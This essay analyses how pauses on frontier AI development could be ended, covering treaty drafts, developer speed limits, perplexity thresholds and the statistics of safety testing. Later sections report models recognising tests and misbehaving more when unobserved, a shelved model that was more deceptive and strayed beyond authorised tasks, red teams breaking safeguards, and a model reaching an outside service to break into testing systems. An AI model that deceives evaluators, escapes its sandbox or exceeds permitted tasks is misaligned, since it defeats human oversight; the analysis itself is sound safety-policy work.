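The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI developers to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would ensure any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If developers did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

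The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months, but it set no rule for what would happen if the safety protocols weren't ready by then, and it named nobody to judge whether they were good enough. Six months was also very little time to develop them, given that the US government needed three years to write a policy on risky virus research. These problems had no practical effect because no leading developer paused.

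The October 2025 statement dropped the end date and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it, so a technical solution alone would not end it.

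Both conditions, consensus and public support, are vague. A consensus could mean a vote of some academy or an impression from reading the literature. Public support could mean a referendum, an act of parliament or a run of favorable polls, in one country or in all of them. The statement was a short appeal that tens of thousands of people could sign, so it was bound to leave these details out. But if a government copied its wording into law, the moratorium would continue by default, and no one would be responsible for determining that it should end.

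### A treaty that might last for decades

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a US group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing used to train AI models. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and anyone using more than 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

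The treaty would last until AI development was "no longer catastrophically dangerous". Scher and colleagues suggest what that might require:

- an alignment research field with a record, over years, of solving problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
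- a single, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI with due caution.

The draft suggests that governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, but leaves the details open. It sets no end date, and a state could withdraw with twelve months' notice.

The case for such a long halt rests on uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Leaders could shorten a long halt if alignment turned out to be easier than expected. Lengthening a halt that proved too short would be harder, since developers could by then have trained a system that nobody can control.

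They also think the treaty might end for a bad reason. If governments suspected a secret project, they might have to choose between the risk that it succeeds and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

A limit on computing also weakens over time, even if no one decides to relax it. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for five years, a developer could use 10^24 operations to do what would have taken about 240 times as many at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research on better training methods too, which they admit is normally a bad idea. The ban would have to allow the alignment research needed to end the treaty, but the two kinds of research are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance,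 began as a way of aligning AI systems with what people want and also made chatbots far more useful.

### How earlier treaties end

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, looking for a model to copy. None lists criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its aim. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early.

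| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice for withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least to the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many states don't recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
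| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | No state has withdrawn, but several accuse others of violations |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | No end date | One year, after the first four | No state has withdrawn |
| START (1991), on long-range nuclear weapons | 15 years | Six months | Expired; a successor treaty has since expired too |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

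(Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets three.)

Negotiators of nuclear and biological weapons treaties had no conditions to set for ending the restrictions, because these weapons will be dangerous for as long as anyone can make them. Most supporters of a frontier AI pause, however, expect to want advanced AI eventually. The lack of exit criteria in weapons treaties is therefore weaker evidence against setting them for an AI pause than it first appears.

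### Finke's criteria and grades

Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China that limits training compute, while a few other states retain some ability to build frontier AI. In this scenario, the signatories take the danger about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. They cannot switch off one another's chips, so a state that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation.

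A good relaxation condition would then have four properties:

- *Accuracy*: it comes true when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or someone tries to keep it from being satisfied.
- *Verifiability*: everyone can tell whether it has come true, from evidence that all the signatories trust.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: a state that changes its mind about the risks still has a plausible way out.
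- *Precedent*: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict, because it is easy to check whether a date has passed but hard to check whether the world is ready. None of the four criteria covers public consent, which the 2025 statement treats as essential.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
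|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Greater preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

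*Preparedness* covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with problems such as cyberattacks and job losses. It gets the best grade for accuracy, but somebody has to define it. Finke considers asking a council of experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. However, governments might reject the answer because they are more cautious than the experts or care more about unemployment.

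The council could instead judge narrower achievements, as mathematicians judge solutions to a published list of prize problems. It might ask for mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, for a system that well-paid testers cannot trick into harmful output, or for a full account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers. States might also have to publish plans for handling mass job losses. Finke does not recommend any of these in particular and considers none sufficient alone.

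Some of the grades are open to question. A condition based on the absence of incidents gets a medium for accuracy, the same as a global project, but "low" seems better. Incidents during a pause would come mainly from models within the limit. Ten years without incidents would suggest that people had learned to live with those models, but we would learn little about much stronger ones. Finke calls the evidence "weak" and adds that someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A company that wanted it to end would have a motive to hide them.

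The high grade for verifiability is generous too. One database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Signatories would have to agree on how low the count must be and which incidents to blame on the AI system rather than its user or owner. It would work better to let a serious incident block a planned relaxation, without treating a quiet period as enough to justify one.

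Finke rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low in the text, since comparable treaties generally let states leave, but as "medium" in the table. The low rating seems closer to the evidence, although the UN Charter has no termination clause. The inconsistency matters little, because precedent carries the least weight.

### Five years, two years and four months

Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing its limits. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and the signatories would then have to accept them. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the ozone treaties, in which states first committed to research and settled the binding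 limits two years later. In an AI agreement the limits would apply from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

The recommended type of condition, which leaves the terms to a named organisation, is the only one without a grade for accuracy or verifiability, because both depend on what the organisation writes. The grades therefore can't support the recommendation on the criterion Finke ranks first. The case for this approach is that nobody can write good conditions today, and people would know more after watching safety research under a limit for a few years. That is reasonable, and naming an organisation and a deadline avoids Amazon's situation of waiting for a Congress that had promised nothing.

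The proposal is weakest in the fifth year, when the pause would lapse unless the signatories agreed to extend it. A government that wanted to resume development could end the pause by withholding its consent, whatever the organisation had found. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of signatories decide if unanimity looks unlikely, which would help unless the reluctant government belonged to that subset. A pause that continued by default would be safer, but fewer states might sign it. Better training methods would also have weakened the computing limit over the five years. Finke accepts this and says such a limit would not really pause AI development.

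Any state could also leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event. The period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took around four months, so a signatory that detected the construction and gave notice on the first day would be free to respond as the data centre opened. Four months is fairly short, at about the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that other researchers had compared. Finke would omit the clause if no outside country could catch up.

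### A waiting period for each new model

The proposals of late 2026 come from the developers themselves and are much narrower. They address *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it as a spectrum from routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to a model that builds its successor with no human involvement. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier.

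The speed limit is a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". During that time a developer could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

This condition is easy to check and requires only that time pass. Unless the agency has acted, the developer may proceed on day 61 or day 91, whether or not anyone has found the model to be safe. The wait's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the testers and evaluators in the other parts of the law could find a serious problem within two or three months, and on how much evidence the agency needed to extend the wait. Someone would also have to decide which models are "significantly" better, since the waiting period applies only to those.

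Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) estimates the resulting delay. If Anthropic could still stop its AI for six more generations of models, six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months on the same assumptions. Both figures are generous because Häggström assumes that nothing useful happens during a wait, whereas researchers could continue using the previous model.

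### Limits based on perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligent AI becomes. They also say developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people themselves become more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

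In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls a threshold with a precondition a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". This criticism is fair as long as nobody has said where the first threshold is or what would satisfy its precondition. But a threshold with a precondition is a stronger barrier than a waiting period, so the criticism is too harsh about the structure.

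OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure the thresholds the week before. Developers would agree on limits based on *perplexity* and other measurements, and would not cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the score depends on the probability *p* it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the *N* tokens of a test text:

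*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of log p over all N tokens*

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options. A lower perplexity is better. Developers also call the log-perplexity the *pretraining loss* because they measure it after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

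OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If limits were set in steps of 0.1, developers would have taken four and a half years to use up a step at the old rate but would take less than eight months at the new one, so the safety milestone for the next step would have to be ready far sooner.

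Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. None of the improvement from that stage shows up in the pretraining loss.

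Evidence from OpenAI's models supports the first objection. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. An agreement among developers in 2023 to stay at about GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

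One objection to a perplexity limit is that companies could game it because of how perplexity is calculated. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and a single such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. By this measure it would be the worst possible model and the furthest from any limit. Auditors would catch such a crude trick, but a company could also change its training objective or how it divides text into tokens, and it might then be unclear whether the company was cheating.

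Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also worry about what happens when a limit is lifted. Companies would keep finding better training methods under the limit, and once it rose, they could apply them all at once and quickly get close to where they would have been without it. To avoid such a jump, a pause could end in small steps, or it could restrict research on training methods as well. Larsen and colleagues favor restricting the research.

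They still support a perplexity limit, as long as "a reasonable third party" decides whether companies comply, and they point out that Pachocki named no one for that role. They argue that a flawed standard can be amended and that some delay is worth having. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer this way, because a limit that shifts effort into a training stage with its own alignment problems might do harm before anyone amends it.

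The choice of judge matters more because the companies making the proposals have a stake in the result. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The leader has a reason to favor a pause because it tends to preserve the order of the competitors.

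### What developers have promised to do alone

Developers had been promising to halt under certain conditions for years before these proposals. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. By implication, a company may resume work when it judges that its safeguards are adequate.

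The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the "critical" level of a dangerous capability, until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and concludes that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The conditions for continuing development could therefore loosen even if OpenAI's own safeguards had not improved.

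Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures were inadequate for the models' capabilities, and to resume once adequate measures were in place. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and also thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told the magazine that it would not have helped anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors continued.

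The revision changed what would end a halt as well as what would start one. The old policy required Anthropic to finish its safety measures before resuming, but under the new one, a rival could end Anthropic's obligation by catching up, even if the measures were unfinished. A serious argument for this change is that if the more careful company stops and the others don't, the most capable systems will come from the less careful ones. But the change also makes the promise weakest in a close race, when companies have the strongest motive to cut corners.

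In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, because its safety and security measures weren't ready. It said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that it would extend the delay if it was still not satisfied in January, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*. Unlike most of the proposals, this halt has both a date and a condition for ending, but Anthropic alone decides whether the condition is met. The outside evaluators who had begun working inside the company could in principle say whether they agree.

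In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

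OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model, because of its own safety tests, which is evidence that such promises can put a company at a disadvantage. It is less clear what ended the halt, because OpenAI replaced Astra with a successor within about two months instead of fixing it. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests, and the score OpenAI required, to tell whether the successor was safer or the company had become less strict.

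The halt also applied only to release. OpenAI kept developing more capable models, and Mowshowitz describes a huge leap in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and another gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Withholding a model is enough if the danger lies in what customers do with it, but does not address any danger from models that help build their successors inside the company.

Finke suggests that companies make these frameworks more useful for a treaty. The frameworks now mostly describe what is *necessary* before a company releases its current generation of models, but governments that want to end a pause need to know what would be *sufficient*.

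### No exit, or no pause

Some people would rather have no exit condition. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre as arguing that humanity should never develop AI beyond certain levels. Any written condition gives companies a target, and those with billions at stake will work hard to satisfy its wording. A mistaken decision to resume might also be the last one people get to make. Altman and Brockman, perhaps unintentionally, give another reason when they write that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future. If they are right, better alignment research can't justify removing the limit entirely, and only an increase in people's own abilities could justify raising it very far.

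A pause treaty with no exit condition could still end if all parties consented, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make and leave agreements. Each party would therefore have a veto over ending the pause, but no criteria for using it. This protects against a hasty exit, but a single state could prolong the pause long after the danger had passed, perhaps because it was behind in AI and wanted the delay. Finke worries that states with no lawful way out become more likely to cheat.

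Others oppose any pause. In April 2023 the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued publicly against the six-month proposal. Ng thought that it would hold back valuable applications and that only governments could enforce it, which would set a terrible precedent. LeCun wanted to regulate products rather than research. Amodei has asked for a slower pace, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

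Scher and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the US lead and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, which supports Amodei's point about rivals. They therefore propose including China and verifying its compliance. Much of the disagreement is about whether states can detect a hidden training run and how likely current methods are to produce a safe superintelligence.

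Häggström rejects the argument from competition altogether. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its rivals do the same. In late 2026 this position became known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and the writer Scott Alexander published an essay against it. A developer that stopped for this reason would still need to say when it might start again. It could wait until its rivals stopped too, which would mean relying on companies that had promised nothing, or until it had proof of safety, in which case it would first have to say what proof it would accept.

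## How far the lessons apply to frontier AI development

Anyone who wanted to write down what proof would justify ending a frontier pause would have no direct precedent to work from. The nearest evidence is the record of suspended chatbots, taxis and cameras. The argument for relying on it has five premises:

1. Regulators have the most leverage over a developer before it resumes.
2. They should therefore make essential remedies preconditions rather than later duties.
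3. Someone other than the developer must be able to check that it has met them.
4. A named body and a default rule must settle doubtful cases.
5. Frontier AI development resembles the suspended products closely enough for these lessons to apply to it.

If all five hold, an agreement on a frontier pause should list its preconditions for resuming, let outsiders test them, and state who decides and what happens if they cannot decide. A reader can accept this without wanting a pause, because it concerns only how a pause should end.

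### Leverage and preconditions

There is moderate evidence that regulators have the most leverage before a suspended service resumes. OpenAI met most of Italy's preconditions within weeks. After ChatGPT returned, OpenAI mishandled the information campaign but did deliver age verification.

A pause on frontier development might give developers less reason to meet its conditions quickly than past suspensions did. OpenAI lost its whole Italian service, whereas a paused frontier developer could probably keep selling its existing models and would lose only future income. If the pause covered every developer, none would have to fear falling behind, as Cruise did while Waymo expanded. Letting each developer resume as soon as it met the conditions would restore the urgency, but it would also reward whoever found the easiest way to pass.

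Leverage could also fall further after frontier development resumes than after a product returns to the market. If the Garante had blocked ChatGPT again, Italy would have been roughly where it was before. A government can order a developer to stop using a dangerous model, but it can't recall stolen copies or published weights. So the claim about leverage seems at least as plausible for frontier development as for chatbots.

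Making every essential remedy a precondition for lifting a suspension is harder, because someone has to be able to specify each remedy. A regulator can't require a developer to bring risk below a limit that nobody has stated, for example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them.

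Some remedies also can't be carried out until the pause ends. A developer can't monitor a new model before training it, so the regulator can only check beforehand whether the monitoring works on an older model. Ending the pause in steps would help, because the regulator could require the developer to fulfill the duties that follow one step before allowing the next.

### What a passed test proves

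The case for outside checks is strong. Regulators relied on companies' own accounts of Replika's age gate and Grok's filters, and both safeguards turned out to be weak when other people tested them. But even honest and competent testers can show less than one might expect.

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get a dangerous answer from a model and never get one. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

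*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Three hundred trials without a failure are good evidence that a model fails less than about 1% of the time. They don't show that it never fails, and they don't measure its actual failure rate, which could be far below 1%. Even with a bound of 1 in 10,000, a model that handles ten million requests a day could fail a thousand times a day.

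*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to eight widely used sets of safety tests. The largest had 2,100 prompts, so a model with a perfect score on it could still fail up to 0.14% of the time. Kaur concludes that such tests are adequate for common failures but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, as *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also stresses. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too. Suppose 30,000 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 between answers in the same family. Under the standard correction that Kaur uses, these prompts carry about as much information as 8,800 independent ones, and the bound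 rises to roughly 1 in 2,900. Measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026).

Determined misusers are a bigger problem for the rule. A random sample of requests shows how often a model fails by chance, but an attacker searches for a request that makes it fail, then repeats it and tells others. A failure that occurs once in a million random requests can occur every time once somebody knows how to cause it. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. In a later challenge open to the public, several people did so within five days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. But the time its testers needed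 to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Kaur would count an attacker's whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last. One campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose a *red team*, a group hired to attack a model, breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, that is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts without a failure in a test for failures that occur once in a thousand requests. But someone would first have to measure those two percentages by trying the team on models already known to be safe or unsafe. Kaur writes that developers often build suitable unsafe models, but almost none report how often their testers break them.

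Models that can recognise a test pose a different problem, because they may behave better in tests than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that models did little better than chance at telling genuine coding sessions from the institute's imitations. When asked, though, they could distinguish the institute's sabotage tests from real use.

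Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous tasks. Yet suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a simulated test, then carried out the instruction. OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research found stronger evidence of an effect. When researchers suppressed models' reasoning about being tested, covert misbehaviour increased (summarised in *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026).

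Running more trials can't solve the problem of a model behaving differently in tests than in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests but 25% of real use, under a rule that allows up to 10%. The model passes, and a longer test only makes the 5% estimate more precise. A failed test is still useful evidence, however, because it shows that the model is capable of the dangerous behavior.

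### Two errors and the default rule

It is hard to argue against drafting rules that name who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that most company policies do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto over actions such as pausing development. In Italy, no official is responsible for declaring that the condition for ending the face recognition moratorium has been met. The default rule is more contentious because it determines which mistakes people make when the evidence is doubtful.

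*Lifting too early* means ending a pause while resuming is still too dangerous, and *holding too long* means continuing it after the danger has fallen far enough. In an invented example, a panel can't agree on ten applications to resume, four of which are in fact too dangerous to approve.

| If the panel can't agree | Lifted too early | Held too long |
|---|---|---|
| The pause continues | 0 | 6 |
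| The pause lapses | 4 | 0 |

In this example, letting the pause lapse by default means lifting it too early four times, while continuing it by default means holding it too long six times. Someone who considers the two errors equally bad should therefore prefer that it lapse. Continuing becomes the better default once lifting too early is more than one and a half times as bad as holding too long, so someone who thinks it is a hundred times worse should strongly prefer that the pause continue.

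People disagree widely about that ratio. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. He still calls for a slower pace. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear human extinction, which would make lifting a suspension too early incomparably worse than lifting it too late.

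Kaur turns the ratio into a number of trials. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. If the dangerous failure rate is 1%, the regulator needs 915 trials without a failure to accept that the model fails at half that rate. If the dangerous rate is 0.01%, it needs 92,097.

Better evidence can reduce both errors, which a default rule can't do. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 trials and the test requires 30,000 trials without a failure, a model ten times safer than the limit would still fail the test about 26% of the time by chance. A test that allowed one failure in 47,400 trials would reject that model only about 8% of the time. A model right at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing either test.

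### Where frontier development differs

Frontier AI development resembles the suspended products in several ways. Some of the companies are the same, with similar commercial motives. A regulator would again be dealing with a company that knows more about its system than anyone else and would find it easier to describe a remedy than to prove that it works. The lessons about naming a judge, setting dates and choosing a default rest mostly on these similarities. Other lessons depend on features of the suspended products that frontier development doesn't share.

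One difference is that a frontier pause stops developers from training the models people are worried about, so inspectors can't test those models the way the Garante could have tested Replika's age gate. They could test today's models and safety methods, then estimate how far the results would hold for something more capable. Even for existing models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that testing before release can't anticipate every way they might fail.

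Serious harm might also come before any warning. Most of the product suspensions followed something visible, such as a data leak, an injured pedestrian or large numbers of sexualised images. These incidents harmed the people affected, but everyone else could still learn from them. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that this may not work if the first serious accident is irreversible or global.

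Harm could also begin before release. UK AISI reported that a model tried to get into the institute's testing systems during a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to do this. It set off an alarm and did no damage, but a rule that applied only when a product went on sale would not have covered this attempt.

Foreign rivals matter more in a pause on frontier development. While ChatGPT was offline in Italy, a competitor could have taken OpenAI's Italian customers without making anyone's data less safe. If one country paused frontier development, developers elsewhere might build the dangerous system instead. Finke estimates that the US leads China by around seven months, so on current trends a longer US pause could give up that lead. A condition for resuming therefore has to address both safety and what others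 are doing, and the two can conflict, as they do in Anthropic's revised scaling policy.

An agreement among the main powers would reduce this problem, but it would lack an authority like the Garante, with power over everyone involved. In September 2026, governments were still struggling to agree on how to manage AI's safety and benefits, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. If countries disputed whether one of them had resumed too early, they might turn to threats instead of a court. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

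The governments enforcing a pause might also want the technology. The Garante had nothing to gain from ChatGPT's return, so it could judge OpenAI's changes fairly impartially. A government that sees advanced AI as a source of military or economic power would be more like New Orleans, which banned face recognition and whose police later worked around the ban. Barnett and Scher consider a future in which the US government itself races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In that case the applicant and the inspector could answer to the same president, and an outside check would have to come from another country or an international body.

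Relocation also works differently for frontier AI. A dangerous model could affect people in a country wherever it was trained, so in this respect frontier development is more like Clearview's database than Cruise's cars. OpenAI changed which authority was in charge when it set up its Irish office, but moving a frontier project is harder because training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are difficult to move or hide. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

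The suspended chatbots also returned largely unchanged apart from the remedies. Frontier developers would probably return from a pause with better methods, which is why Larsen and colleagues fear a jump in capability when a limit rises. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate cited in the draft treaty, tripling the limit after a two-year pause would have the same effect as raising it 27-fold at the start of the pause. Finke adds that developers who expect a pause to expire could use the remaining time to prepare, so announcing an end date may make the jump bigger.

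These differences weaken some lessons more than others. A government could apply the lessons about preconditions and outside checks to a company in its own country much as it would to a chatbot, provided it didn't badly want the result itself. The lessons about leverage are much less useful between countries, because no regulator can stop a great power from using its own data centres. No case in the record shows how to use tests of one system to infer that a more capable one will be safe.

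The closest precedent may be the US pause on risky virus research. It covered a class of research rather than a product, and people feared a catastrophe that hadn't happened. But the US government could enforce that pause by withholding research funding, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI development.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below would relax a pause by one step. It assumes an agreement that limits training compute. The numbers are invented, though 30,000 trials without a failure do correspond to a bound of 1 in 10,000.

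1. A developer may train with three times the current compute limit once the Panel certifies that the developer's most capable existing model has passed both tests below.
2. The model gives no seriously dangerous answer in 30,000 varied trials that inspectors design to look like ordinary use, with material the developer has never seen.
3. Three separate red teams, each of which has already broken a deliberately unsafe model, spend 500 hours each attacking the model and fail to break its safeguards.
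4. The Panel consists of five experts whom the signatories appoint. It decides within 60 days, with at least three votes. If neither side has three votes, the current limit stays.
5. A developer that fails may apply again after 90 days, and inspectors then use new material.
6. The developer lets inspectors run the same tests on its new, larger model before using that model in its own research. If it refuses, or the model fails, the old limit returns.

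In the first case, a model gives 30,000 harmless answers and all three red teams give up. The Panel certifies it, and the developer may train a larger one. The trials suggest that the existing model fails less than about once in 10,000 ordinary requests, if it behaved in them as it would in real use. The red teams' failure is some evidence about attackers, but how much depends on how often the same teams also break safe models, which the clause doesn't cover. Neither result shows that the larger model will be safe, so the permitted step is small and the developer must later let inspectors test the new model. If it doesn't, the suspension is reimposed.

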